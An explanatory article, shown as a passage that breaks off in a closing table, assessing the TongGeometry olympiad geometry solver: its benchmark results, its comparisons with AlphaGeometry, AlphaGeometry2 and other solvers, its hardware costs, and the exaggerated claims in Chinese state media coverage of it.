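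The training data of *GenesisGeo*, another system, illustrates the shortage, since about 90% of its problems need only one auxiliary point. If TongGeometry's data had the same share, and each further point made a problem ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of its 70.7 million unique configurations would need exactly three. That would still be more than 600,000 examples, but by the earlier count, a ten-point figure alone has 1.5 billion possible three-point sequences.

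The shortage of examples matters more because long sequences are also harder to find by search. If the policy model gives the right construction a probability of 1 in 20 at each stage, it gives the right sequence of three a probability of only 1 in 8,000. The first of the three points may also produce no useful facts until the others are in place, so the engine can't confirm that the search is on the right path. An accurate value model would help most with long sequences, but it has the fewest examples of them to learn from.

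Asking for all the points at once doesn't solve the problem. ByteDance's team tried this with Seed-Geometry and got much worse results than when it asked for one construction at a time. GenesisGeo also works in stages, adding each accepted point to the problem before it asks for the next. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches in parallel, some of which may add many points at once, and shares the facts they derive about the original figure between them. Its proof of a problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist adds 13 points, so systems of this type can find long sequences.

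The other weakness Zhang and colleagues name is translating a statement into drawing actions. In the 2024 problem, both proofs depend on points e and f, which the translation introduced, so the policy model only had to supply Z.

Chervonyi and colleagues automated part of this work for AlphaGeometry2. They gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, several dozen hand-translated problems as examples. They asked it for five translations of each new problem and had it combine them into one. This worked for 33 of the 44 IMO problems that AlphaGeometry2's language can express. At the 2024 IMO itself, people still translated the problem.

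Some problem statements don't give an order in which to draw the figure. Chervonyi and colleagues' example is a triangle whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2IB, where the condition on I restricts the triangle. AlphaGeometry2 accepts such a statement directly and searches numerically for a drawing, moving all the points together until every condition holds. It found drawings for 43 of the 44 problems. TongGeometry needs a list of drawing actions, so a person has to work out how to construct the triangle before the solver can start.

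## Benchmark results and the comparison with AlphaGeometry

TongGeometry's best-known result is that it solved all thirty statements in IMO-AG-30. This is limited evidence of its ability, because a test set for a geometry solver can include only problems that someone has managed to translate into the solver's language. IMO-AG-30 leaves out a third of the IMO's geometry problems from the years it covers.

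### What IMO-AG-30 contains

Trinh and colleagues made the set to test AlphaGeometry, translating the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2022 that its language could express. The thirty statements come from only 28 problems, according to LMCRC's *imo_ag_30*, a documentation page for a later geometry engine. Problem 2 of 2002 and Problem 1 of 2008 each became two statements because the original software could handle only one goal at a time.

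Chervonyi and colleagues count 45 geometry problems at the IMO between 2000 and 2024, which they write as 50 statements and call IMO-AG-50. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, list them one by one. Of the 45 problems, 42 date from 2022 or earlier, so IMO-AG-30 lacks 14 problems from its own period. In this table, 2001/1 means Problem 1 of 2001:

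| Probable reason for the gap | Missing problems | AlphaGeometry2's score |
|---|---|---|
| Inequalities, variable numbers of points and the like | 2001/1, 2002/6, 2003/3, 2006/1, 2006/6, 2020/6 | 0 of 6 |
| Other conditions or goals that the language lacked | 2001/5, 2009/4, 2014/3, 2018/6, 2021/4 | 4 of 5 |
| Apparently within the language, but awkward to draw | 2005/1, 2007/2, 2013/3 | 3 of 3 |

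Problem 1 of 2006 requires a proof that one segment is at least as long as another. Neither AlphaGeometry's language nor AlphaGeometry2's can express this inequality. In the second group, Problem 4 of 2009 is to find the possible sizes of an angle, and Problem 3 of 2014 includes conditions on the differences between angles.

Problem 3 of 2013 asks for a proof that a triangle has a right angle, given that the centre of a certain circle lies on the triangle's circumcircle. The difficulty here is different because this condition restricts the triangle itself, as IA = 2IB did in the earlier example. LMCRC suggests that Trinh and colleagues may have left out all three problems in the last group because AlphaGeometry's drawing program handled such conditions poorly.

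TongGeometry would face the same obstacles. It needs each figure written as a list of drawing actions, and none of the nine kinds of fact in its printed proofs can express an inequality. China Daily (2026) reported that it can solve all IMO geometry problems from 2000 onward, which goes well beyond what the benchmark can support. For example, AlphaGeometry2 solves every problem in IMO-AG-30 but only seven of the 14 problems missing from it.

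### The human averages

IMO judges give each solution between 0 and 7 points, whereas a program either proves a statement or doesn't. To compare contestants with programs, Trinh and colleagues divided the contestants' scores by seven, so a score of 4 counts as 0.57 of a problem. On this scale, the average contestant solves 15.2 of the thirty problems. Bronze medallists average 19.3, silver medallists 22.9 and gold medallists 25.9.

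The gold average is about six points out of seven per problem, reflecting many complete proofs and some partial ones. A gold medallist with full marks on every problem would score 30, so a system could beat the average without beating the best contestants.

Trinh and colleagues call the comparison approximate, and some of its flaws favour the program while others favour the contestants. A program gets no credit for a nearly finished proof. But it receives a statement that a person has already translated, sometimes with useful points added, and it has no algebra or combinatorics problems to solve in the same sitting. The gold average is also biased slightly upward, because medals depend on the total mark and contestants are therefore more likely to win gold in a year when the geometry problems suit them.

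In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues claim that TongGeometry was the first method to surpass IMO gold medallists. In the journal abstract, they add the qualifier "on this specific dataset". They are more explicit in the article itself, in a passage quoted in a *South China Morning Post* report that Peking University reprinted: "we do not claim TongGeometry surpasses an average IMO gold medallist in geometry generally".

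Even on this dataset, TongGeometry was first only if combinations of existing programs don't count. Eight months before the preprint, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* had reported 27 out of 30 for AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's algebraic method, which is also above 25.9. Wu's method solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Its proofs are hard to read, but readability doesn't affect the benchmark score.

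### The scores

Zhang and colleagues gave every system 90 minutes per problem and report these results:

| Solver | IMO-AG-30 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 0 | 6 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 74 |
| TongGeometry's engine alone | 18 | 101 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

GPT-4o and o1-preview were general-purpose language models from OpenAI, and their scores are now outdated. They worked from the original wording of each problem and often made logical errors or invented intermediate results. Some of their few successes were marked generously, because the models often just cited a known theorem they were supposed to prove, and Zhang and colleagues accepted this as correct. A year later, Zhao and colleagues' language model, working with a symbolic engine, solved 44 of the 50 statements in IMO-AG-50.

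On IMO-AG-30, TongGeometry solved every problem that AlphaGeometry solved, plus the five it missed. If the two systems were equally good, and each problem that only one of them solved were equally likely to go to either, TongGeometry would get all five once in 32 times. That is fairly good evidence that TongGeometry is better, given how small the benchmark is. However, the benchmark had been public for eleven months when the preprint appeared, so TongGeometry's developers could have used it to measure their progress and adjust the system. AlphaGeometry's developers, who created the benchmark, had the same opportunity.

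The two teams also published different amounts of evidence. Trinh and colleagues released AlphaGeometry's proofs for the benchmark and sent its solutions to the 2000 and 2015 problems to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. The TongGeometry preprint gives proofs for only one problem, which is from the 2024 IMO and isn't in the benchmark. Accepting the score of 30 therefore means assuming that the engine makes no false deductions, which is reasonable for a rule-based program, though bugs occur. Duan and colleagues warn that mistakes in AlphaGeometry's implementation may have produced faulty proofs, and they had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

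### MO-TG-225

The larger set contains olympiad problems from many sources. Zhang and colleagues assembled it while developing TongGeometry, wrote the problems in TongGeometry's language, and then translated them into AlphaGeometry's. They translated IMO-AG-30 from AlphaGeometry's language into TongGeometry's.

The team may have obtained 225 problems from the pool of 196 that guided the problem search by splitting problems with several goals into separate statements, as Trinh and colleagues did when they turned 28 problems into 30. In that case, at least 29 of the 225 would be additional parts of problems already in the set. One of the two numbers could also be a misprint.

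Using the same pool of 196 problems both to guide the generator and to test the system matters more than the arithmetic, because it makes MO-TG-225 closer to a development set than to an independent test. Developers of learning systems normally keep test problems apart from the examples they consult during the work, since any design choice may suit those examples slightly better than new ones. The 196 problems may also have influenced the engine, because a team that keeps meeting a step its program can't express is likely to add a rule or a drawing action for it.

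Zhang and colleagues state that none of the 225 problems appears in TongGeometry's training data. If so, the models can't have memorised the answers from the generated problems. But the preprint doesn't describe how the team looked for matches. A check for identical problems would miss one with the same figure and auxiliary construction but a different goal, and the generator produces about 95 goals for each pair of figure and construction. Such a check would also miss a problem with one condition changed.

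The statement covers the generated problems, but not the text used to pretrain the underlying language models. That text may include published olympiad solutions, whereas AlphaGeometry's model learned only from synthetic proofs. Any advantage this gives TongGeometry is probably small, because a published solution isn't a list of drawing actions, and pretraining on mathematics helped AlphaGeometry2 little.

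On this set, TongGeometry solved 81 more problems than AlphaGeometry, far too many for chance. Its better engine accounts for only part of the gap, as a count of the problems that each engine left unsolved shows:

| | Left by the engine | Solved with the language models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| TongGeometry, IMO-AG-30 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| AlphaGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 151 | 28 | 19% |
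| TongGeometry, MO-TG-225 | 124 | 82 | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that TongGeometry makes better use of its neural models. The table supports this, but the drop in AlphaGeometry's share from 69% to 19% needs an explanation. The new set seems somewhat harder, since both engines' solve rates are about 14 or 15 percentage points lower on it. That alone wouldn't explain why the drop was so much larger for AlphaGeometry's language model than for TongGeometry's.

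One possible reason is that TongGeometry had an advantage, since the pool had guided the search for its training problems. A second is that a construction that takes one action in TongGeometry's language may need several extra points when translated into AlphaGeometry's. The third is hardware. The preprint doesn't specify the machine on which AlphaGeometry attempted the 225 problems, and on a desktop computer it might have had time for only a small part of its usual search.

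AlphaGeometry's developers tested it on their own larger set, the 231 mostly moderate classical problems mentioned earlier. It solved 98.7% of them, but even a solver without a language model solved 92.2%. AlphaGeometry's score on MO-TG-225 was 45.3%, but its scores on the two sets can't be compared because they depend so much on who picked the problems.

IMO-AG-30 gave AlphaGeometry a similar advantage, because AlphaGeometry's developers had chosen the problems to fit its language. TongGeometry still outperformed AlphaGeometry on that benchmark. This is the best reason to believe that TongGeometry's lead on MO-TG-225 is real, although the size of the lead may be partly due to the choice of problems.

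### Hardware and solving time

TongGeometry needed at most 38 minutes for any problem in IMO-AG-30. It ran on a desktop machine with an Intel i9-13900KF processor and one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. Zhang and colleagues list 32 processor cores, but this chip has 24, which can run 32 threads at once. They report that AlphaGeometry needed 246 cores and four Nvidia V100 cards to stay under 90 minutes.

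The *South China Morning Post* reported that TongGeometry took less than half the time on simpler hardware, but this compares the longest run that Zhang and colleagues recorded, 38 minutes, with AlphaGeometry's time limit of 90 minutes. That limit is a contestant's four and a half hours divided among three problems, and AlphaGeometry may have finished many problems much sooner.

The figure of 246 cores, too, was probably calculated rather than measured. Trinh and colleagues used four graphics cards per problem and a pool of 10,000 processor workers shared by all thirty problems. They recorded how long the engine and the language model took, then calculated how many workers each problem would need to finish alone within a given time limit.

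Total processor time gives a better comparison than elapsed time. At its slowest, TongGeometry used 32 cores for 38 minutes, or about 20 core-hours. AlphaGeometry's 246 cores would use 369 core-hours in 90 minutes, about 18 times as much. This ratio is rough because the cores weren't equally fast, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of it. TongGeometry's 38-minute maximum also covers problems that AlphaGeometry never solved.

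The graphics cards differ more. Nvidia introduced the V100 in 2017 and the RTX 4090 in 2022. In 32-bit arithmetic, one RTX 4090 has a peak speed of about 83 trillion operations per second, compared with about 63 trillion for four V100s together. The four V100s are faster in some of the lower-precision arithmetic that language models use. Comparing four cards with one therefore exaggerates the difference in computing power, although the RTX 4090 is cheaper and easier to buy.

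Zhang and colleagues describe AlphaGeometry's setup as inaccessible to most users. That applies to its full search, but a much smaller search solves most of the problems that the full search does. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of the thirty problems when Trinh and colleagues kept only eight sequences of constructions at a time instead of 512. It also solved 21 when they kept all 512 but stopped after two rounds instead of 16. Most of the full search's computing power thus went into solving four more problems, and someone with a desktop machine could probably have solved about two thirds of the set.

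All these figures concern solving a problem with a finished system. Generating the training data took about the same amount of compute for both systems, more than seven million core-hours each. The desktop machine that solves an IMO problem in 38 minutes would need about 27 years to repeat TongGeometry's search for training problems. The preprint doesn't report the additional compute used to train the two language models. "Consumer-grade" therefore fairly describes the hardware needed to use the system, but not the hardware needed to build one from scratch.

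### AlphaGeometry2

TongGeometry's journal version appeared thirteen months after its preprint. In between, in February 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues released their paper on AlphaGeometry2, which they published in a journal in October. AlphaGeometry2 itself was older than TongGeometry's preprint. At the IMO in July 2024, it proved Problem 4 within 30 seconds.

AlphaGeometry2 solves 42 of the 50 statements in IMO-AG-50 (84%), compared with 27 (54%) for the first AlphaGeometry. Some of the improvement comes from a wider language. AlphaGeometry could express only 33 of the statements (66%), so no solver using its language could have solved more. AlphaGeometry2 can express 44. Its language can express problems that require finding the size of an angle or the ratio of two lengths, and statements that a sum of several lengths or angles equals another. It also covers the locus problems and restricted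 figures described earlier.

It solved every statement it could express except Problem 6 of 2018 and Problem 6 of 2023. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that people solve these with techniques the engine lacks, such as inversion, a transformation that can turn circles into lines. The engine might still find a proof without them, but the proof would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

On IMO-AG-30, AlphaGeometry2 solves all thirty statements, so it ties with TongGeometry. Published results allow these comparisons:

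| Test | TongGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-AG-30, full system | 30 | 30 |
| IMO-AG-30, simpler search | 28 (no value model) | 28 (one search tree) |
| IMO-AG-30, engine alone | 18 | 15 |
| IMO-AG-50 | no score | 42 |
| Thirty hard IMO shortlist statements | no score | 20 |
| MO-TG-225 | 183 | no score |

Chervonyi and colleagues took TongGeometry's numbers from its preprint, so nobody ran the two systems side by side. The only clear difference in the table is that TongGeometry's engine solves three more problems than the other engine. Both full systems reach the maximum score, so the test can't rank them.

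The shortlist statements leave more room for improvement. Chervonyi and colleagues took 29 problems from the difficult end of the 2002 to 2022 shortlists that had not appeared at the IMO and could be expressed in AlphaGeometry2's language. AlphaGeometry2 failed on a third of the resulting statements, so a system can score perfectly on IMO-AG-30 and still be far from mastering olympiad geometry. TongGeometry's developers didn't choose these problems, so the set would be a useful test of their system if someone could translate the statements into drawing actions.

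IMO-AG-50 also supports the caveat about gold medallists. They average 40.9 on the fifty statements, just below AlphaGeometry2's 42. If Chervonyi and colleagues calculated the human averages for both sets in the same way, subtracting the scores on IMO-AG-30 gives the result for the other twenty:

| | IMO-AG-30 | Other 20 statements | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 15.0 | 40.9 |
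| AlphaGeometry2 | 30 | 12 | 42 |

The twenty additional problems are harder for people too, since the gold medallists' average falls from 86% to 75%. AlphaGeometry2's score falls further, from 100% to 60%, which is below the medallists' average. Its lead over them comes entirely from the problems that suited the first AlphaGeometry's language. TongGeometry may do better or worse than AlphaGeometry2 on the additional problems, and its score on IMO-AG-30 gives little indication of which, because both systems reached the same score there.

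Chervonyi and colleagues reject the earlier gold-medal claim for AlphaGeometry and Wu's method because it covered only a subset of IMO problems. The same objection applies to TongGeometry, which they don't mention at that point.

The systems' hardware can't be clearly compared either. AlphaGeometry2 runs on Google's own chips, and its paper doesn't state how many the parallel searches used. Zhang and colleagues contrast a desktop machine with a large installation, and that contrast may well hold for AlphaGeometry2 too, but their published figures cover only the original AlphaGeometry. Outside researchers can't check this because Google shares the symbolic engine but not the code for the full search.

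Without a direct test of TongGeometry on IMO-AG-50, the closest substitute is the result for Seed-Geometry, ByteDance's redesigned successor, which solves 43 of the 50 statements. That is one more than AlphaGeometry2, but *Seed-Prover* describes changes to the language, the engine and the search, so the score can't be treated as TongGeometry's. Even IMO-AG-50 may soon be too easy to separate the best systems. In August 2026, *MechGeo* reported Lean proofs of Problem 2 from that year's IMO and of 43 past IMO geometry problems, though experts had first corrected some of the translated statements of the past problems.

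## Whether a solver needs trained guidance or a special engine

A trained policy model raises TongGeometry's score on IMO-AG-30 from 18 to 28. HAGeo, a solver without a neural network, also gains 10 problems, from 15 to 25, by adding points at random. Zhang and colleagues do not report running TongGeometry's engine with random constructions, so it is unclear how much of the system's gain comes from training and how much from having more attempts. Solvers that omit or replace one of TongGeometry's parts provide some evidence.

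### Adding points without a neural network

Duan and colleagues designed HAGeo to run only on ordinary processors. Its engine combines a deductive database with algebra, as AlphaGeometry's does, but is about 20 times faster. If the engine can't prove the goal, the program picks six extra points one after another, adds them all to the figure, and runs the engine again. It makes up to 4,096 attempts at each problem in IMO-AG-30. The random version creates each point by applying a random action to random objects.

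Random points work surprisingly well because a useless point only wastes time. If a proof needs one particular point, and each random choice has a 1% chance of producing it, about 6% of attempts will include it, so at least one of 4,096 attempts is almost certain to. If the proof needs three such points, the whole search succeeds about 37% of the time, and if it needs four, about 1.4%.

The full version of HAGeo draws the figure in coordinates and searches for points that lie on more lines or circles than their definition requires. A candidate may be the point where three lines meet, or a midpoint, reflection or foot of a perpendicular that happens to fall on another line. The midpoint of AB doesn't qualify just by lying on line AB, because its definition already puts it there. The program then chooses among the candidates at random and mixes in some purely random constructions.

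Both of TongGeometry's proofs of the 2024 IMO problem depend on the point Z, which fits this description. Z is the reflection of A in the incentre I, and two tangents to the incircle meet the line AI at Z. If the translated figure contains these lines, HAGeo's rules would generate Z both as a reflection and as an intersection. HAGeo solved this problem in less than 20 seconds.

With these heuristics, HAGeo solves 28 of the 30 problems, as many as TongGeometry without its value model. AlphaGeometry's engine solves 18 with hand-written patterns.

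IMO-AG-30 is therefore a poor test of learned guidance, because chance alone solves two thirds of the problems that HAGeo's engine leaves. Duan and colleagues assembled a harder set, HAGeo-409, from olympiad problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Its average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. The columns for HAGeo and the random version give the number of attempts per problem:

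| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random, 2,048 | HAGeo, 2,048 | HAGeo, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

The choice of points matters more on harder problems. On those rated 4 to 5, the heuristics more than double the random version's score. Even with 8,192 attempts, the random version solves only 218 problems, so extra attempts don't make up for poor choices.

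The AlphaGeometry column doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model is worse than choosing constructions at random. Duan and colleagues had the model keep 16 sequences of constructions instead of 512 to fit a 64-core machine and a 90-minute limit. AlphaGeometry also ran on its own engine, which is slower than the HAGeo engine that the random version used.

Nobody has published a score for TongGeometry on HAGeo-409. HAGeo solves only nine of that benchmark's 65 problems rated 5 or higher, so those problems would be a much better test than IMO-AG-30 of whether TongGeometry's policy model finds constructions that simple rules miss. On IMO-AG-30, which is easier, the model may mainly save computing time. HAGeo's 4,096 attempts, with a limit of 60 seconds for each engine run, could take up to 68 core-hours per problem. TongGeometry used at most about 20 core-hours per problem, plus a graphics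 card.

### Changing the engine and the training data

Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, tested the same untrained language models with two different engines. One was AlphaGeometry's and the other their own, Euclidea, which follows Euclid's *Elements* and avoids full angles so that it can also handle problems that ask for a value. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 100,000 generated problems and used it with Euclidea. The table combines their scores on IMO-AG-30 with those of HAGeo and TongGeometry:

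| Engine | Alone | Guidance without geometry training | Guidance trained on geometry problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's | 14 | 17 (GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 25 |
| Euclidea | 16 | 17 (GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 22 |
| HAGeo's | 15 | 25 (random), 28 (heuristics) | no score |
| TongGeometry's | 18 | no score | 28 (policy), 30 (policy and value) |

With Euclidea, the two general models added one problem to the number solved, and the trained model added six. This is the clearest sign in the table that training helps, though both general models are now old and mostly solved problems that needed at most one extra point.

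HAGeo's engine solved more problems with random points than Euclidea did with the trained model's suggestions. HAGeo can add six points in an attempt, whereas Li and colleagues stopped at four additions. Euclidea also runs out of time on figures with many points. A fast engine can therefore partly make up for poor suggestions. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different hardware, even where they had the same 90-minute limit.

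Euclid-Omni also casts doubt on the need for billions of training problems. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems when its model had trained on 20 million theorems, and Li and colleagues did slightly better with a two-hundredth of that data. But their model was more than forty times larger and had already learned mathematics, so the amount of data wasn't the only difference. Their generator chose its constructions uniformly at random. They suggest using statistics from past problems and favouring symmetry, as TongGeometry does, to make the generated problems more like real ones.

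In another of their tests, Euclidea solves none of the thirty problems without its algebra component. TongGeometry's engine solves 18 without such a component. The difference probably comes from how each engine writes its facts. Euclidea writes equal angles as an equation between quantities, so it needs algebra to combine even simple angle facts, whereas TongGeometry has rules for combining them.

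Seed-Geometry, the solver most similar to TongGeometry, shows that this design can work without a value model. But ByteDance's team changed so many other parts that the effect of each change can't be determined from the solver's score of 43 on IMO-AG-50.

Seed-Geometry's advantage over AlphaGeometry2 is small. *Seed-Prover* reports that Seed-Geometry solved 22 of 39 hard problems from the IMO shortlists, compared with 19 for AlphaGeometry2, but the published results for AlphaGeometry2 cover only 29 of them. At least three of Seed-Geometry's 22 successes are among the other ten, so it solved at most 19 of the 29, no more than AlphaGeometry2.

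### A general language model that uses an engine

Zhao and colleagues replaced the specialised policy model with InternThinker-32B, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. At each step in their system, InternGeometry, the model reasons in ordinary language and then either adds a construction or proposes an intermediate claim, for example that four points lie on a circle. An engine tries to prove the claim, and the model reads the result before its next step. An attempt can last 200 steps. A separate program shortens the history to the main actions and their outcomes, and rejects repeated moves.

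TongGeometry's policy model only suggests constructions, so it can't test a claim in this way. Testing claims seems valuable. InternGeometry solves 44 of the 50 statements in IMO-AG-50, but only 35 when it can't propose claims, and 23 when it also can't write out its reasoning.

The model first trained on 7,000 existing problems, translated into the engine's language, with example solutions. After this training, it proved 22 statements. It then learned by reinforcement on 6,000 generated problems. A step earned a reward only if the attempt ended in a proof and the step was useful, meaning that the engine proved the claim it proposed or the final proof used the construction it added.

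The difficulty of these problems, measured by the length of the engine's proof, changed with the model's ability. If the model earns a reward with probability p, the average strength of the training signal is

2√(p(1 − p)).

This peaks at 1 when p is one half. It falls to about 0.2 when p is 1%, because almost every attempt fails and there is little to learn from comparing them. The program therefore made the problems harder whenever the average reward rose above one half, and easier when it fell below. The model reached 29 statements with only easy problems, 24 with only hard ones, and 38 with the same mixture of problems in no particular order.

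The generator also made sure that its problems needed auxiliary constructions by keeping only the conclusions that the engine could prove with the extra points but not without them.

InternGeometry trained on 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of the 300 million used for AlphaGeometry2. This exaggerates the difference in training data, because one InternGeometry example can be much longer than a list of constructions. InternGeometry trained on 1.9 billion tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, and AlphaGeometry2 on up to a trillion, so the share measured in tokens is about 0.2%. Neither percentage includes the general model's earlier training.

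Solving a problem takes a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues allowed 256 attempts per problem, each averaging 89,600 output tokens, for a total of about 23 million. They limited attempts rather than hours, so their score isn't directly comparable with results under a 90-minute limit. They also improved the engine by adding well-known theorems and support for two names for one point, but didn't report how many problems the engine solves alone.

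Even so, InternGeometry found constructions that earlier systems had missed. For example, AlphaGeometry2 couldn't solve Problem 6 of 2018, which is about a quadrilateral ABCD. InternGeometry added a point T on AC with the angle TDC equal to BDA, and a second point where two circles meet. At each corner of the quadrilateral, the lines to these two points make equal angles with the sides. InternGeometry then reflected T in all four sides and finished with ordinary angle chasing.

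The six statements it failed to solve are the same six that AlphaGeometry2's language can't express, and better guidance can't help with a statement that the engine can't represent.

### Proofs in ordinary language

General language models can avoid this limit because they write proofs in words. Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO (Chen, 2025, *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*) concerns two circles with centres M and N that meet at A and B. The line MN meets the circles at C and D, outside the segment MN, and P is the centre of the circle through A, C and D. The line AP meets the circles again at E and F, and H is the point where the altitudes of triangle PMN meet. Contestants had to prove that the line through H parallel to AP touches the circle through B, E and F.

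The problem statement gives an order for drawing the figure, so it suits a geometry engine. Seed-Geometry solved the problem in two seconds, after people had translated it, and HAGeo took less than 20 seconds. *Aristotle* notes that its own system and Seed-Prover, which both reached gold-medal level with formal proofs, relied on separate programs for geometry.

Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model proved the same problem without such a program. They worked from the official wording and missed only Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. Google DeepMind's chief executive said that the IMO's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI said that three former IMO medallists graded each of its proofs independently and then agreed on a score. The programmer Simon Willison quotes both statements on his weblog. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math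 competition* reports that the organisers couldn't confirm how much computing power the two systems used or whether people had intervened.

The models then available to the public did much worse. According to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, none reached 40% on the 2025 IMO. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that three of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, solved five of the six problems when a program made them repeatedly check and correct their own proofs. Choosing the best of 32 answers had given only 21% to 38%. A system without an engine still needs some way to find false steps, and here the language model did this too.

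By 2026, the IMO was no longer difficult for general models. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an AFP report carried by GMA News, says that Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 got full marks in July, which means they also solved the geometry problem. Companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that the rules prohibited human help. The report doesn't say who graded Huawei's. Deedy Das, an investor, also gave the exam to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that each scored 42 out of 42.

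That year's geometry problem was far from routine. International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that four members of the US team, which came second, got full marks on it, while the other two got nothing. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gives the statement. M and N are the midpoints of the sides AB and AC of a triangle, and K and L are points inside triangles BMC and BNC with

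∠KBA = ∠ACL, ∠LBK = ∠LNC and ∠LCK = ∠BMK.

If O is the centre of the circle through A, K and L, contestants had to prove that OM = ON.

The conditions make K and L depend on each other, so neither can be drawn first. Chen's solution starts with the point X where BK meets AC and the point Y where CL meets AB. Each angle condition then means that four points lie on a circle: B, C, X and Y for the first, B, L, N and X for the second, and C, K, M and Y for the third. These circles also give a way to draw the figure, starting from a chosen point X on AC. The circle through B, C and X meets AB again at Y, the circle through B, N and X meets CY at L, and the circle through C, M and Y meets BX at K.

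Anyone translating the problem into drawing actions for TongGeometry would have to find X and Y, or something equivalent, before the solver could start. X and Y are the first two of the eight auxiliary points in Chen's proof. A language model given the original wording has to find all eight itself, or find another proof.

### Checking, translation and cost

A proof in ordinary language needs a grader who can follow the whole argument. An engine's proof is easier to check, but it can still contain an error. Duan and colleagues found one in AlphaGeometry's published proof of Problem 1 of 2020, where step 9 assumes without proof that three points lie on a line, so they credit AlphaGeometry with 24 of the 30 problems instead of 25. MechGeo's Lean proof of the 2026 problem avoids both difficulties, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original.

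Translating problems into an engine's language is a major difficulty in using one. When Duan and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate olympiad problems into HAGeo's language, only about half could be written as a sequence of constructions. Fewer than a fifth were translated into a form that passed a numerical check, and people had to correct the others that the language could express. General models work without this translation and can also solve algebra, number theory and combinatorics problems, which TongGeometry can't.

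They can also be cheap. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, from the company behind a coding assistant, puts the price of the whole 2026 IMO paper at twelve cents, but that covers a single run, while the scores combine the best result on each problem from several attempts. TongGeometry needs a desktop computer with one graphics card. HAGeo needs only CPUs, but its tests used 64 cores. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that Xiaohongshu planned to release dots-note-3.0 openly and that it is the lightest of three related models, so outside researchers may be able to run such a solver themselves.

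An engine is much harder to replace for generating problems. In a test by Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly solved 69.6% of 1,000 of their generated calculation problems. When Euclidea supplied the solutions and Gemini only put them into words, all the answers were correct. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but even at two cents per problem, a sixth of Cline's price, proofs for TongGeometry's 6.7 billion problems would cost about $134 million. Someone would then have to check them, whereas TongGeometry's engine produces each fact together with its derivation.

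## How the result was presented in China

The journal article on TongGeometry came out on 26 January 2026, and China's state media reported it the next day as a national success. Reporters called the program a general artificial intelligence system and wrote that it had fully surpassed Google DeepMind. Zhang and colleagues use neither description in the preprint or the journal abstract. Two of the researchers made some of the strongest claims to the press, and other strong claims appear only in unattributed text.

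### The January 2026 coverage

The most detailed account was 杨's article in *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. The reporter introduced TongGeometry as the world's first general artificial intelligence system that can both set problems and solve them. 杨 described AlphaGeometry as a "passive solver" that depended on large-scale synthetic data and expensive computing, and TongGeometry as both a top student and a famous teacher who sets elegant new problems. The reporter concluded that the team had developed the key technology itself and fully surpassed the best international work, as represented by DeepMind.

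The article quotes Chi Zhang and Yixin Zhu, who co-wrote the paper. Zhang described the work as a world first, a shift from imitative solving to autonomous creation. Zhu said that the system imitates the intuition and taste of human mathematicians and so achieves "small data, big task". Zhu also called this approach, which doesn't need large amounts of labelled data and develops through its own internal logic, the key to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A shorter version by 杨 (2026), *全球首个!国产AI出的题被收入高规格人类数学竞赛*, omits Zhu's remarks. Its headline describes the inclusion of a Chinese AI's problems in high-level human contests as a world first.

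The *China Daily* story is a wire report that Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, sent out on 27 January. Much of it matches the *Science and Technology Daily* article sentence for sentence, including the quotations. Xinhua may have translated that article, or both may have used the same press release, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Holly Chik's article in the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, is more careful. Peking University reprinted it, and the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* ran it as *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad*. Chik presented the result as a win over "US competitors", but attributed this claim to the developers and didn't call the program general AI. She quoted only from the researchers' written work, including their statement that they don't claim to surpass gold medallists in geometry generally.

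None of these articles quotes anyone outside the team. The main claims changed as follows between the paper and the state media:

| Subject | Preprint and journal abstract | Researchers' remarks to the press | Unattributed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | A neuro-symbolic system for plane geometry | An approach that is key to AGI | A general AI system |
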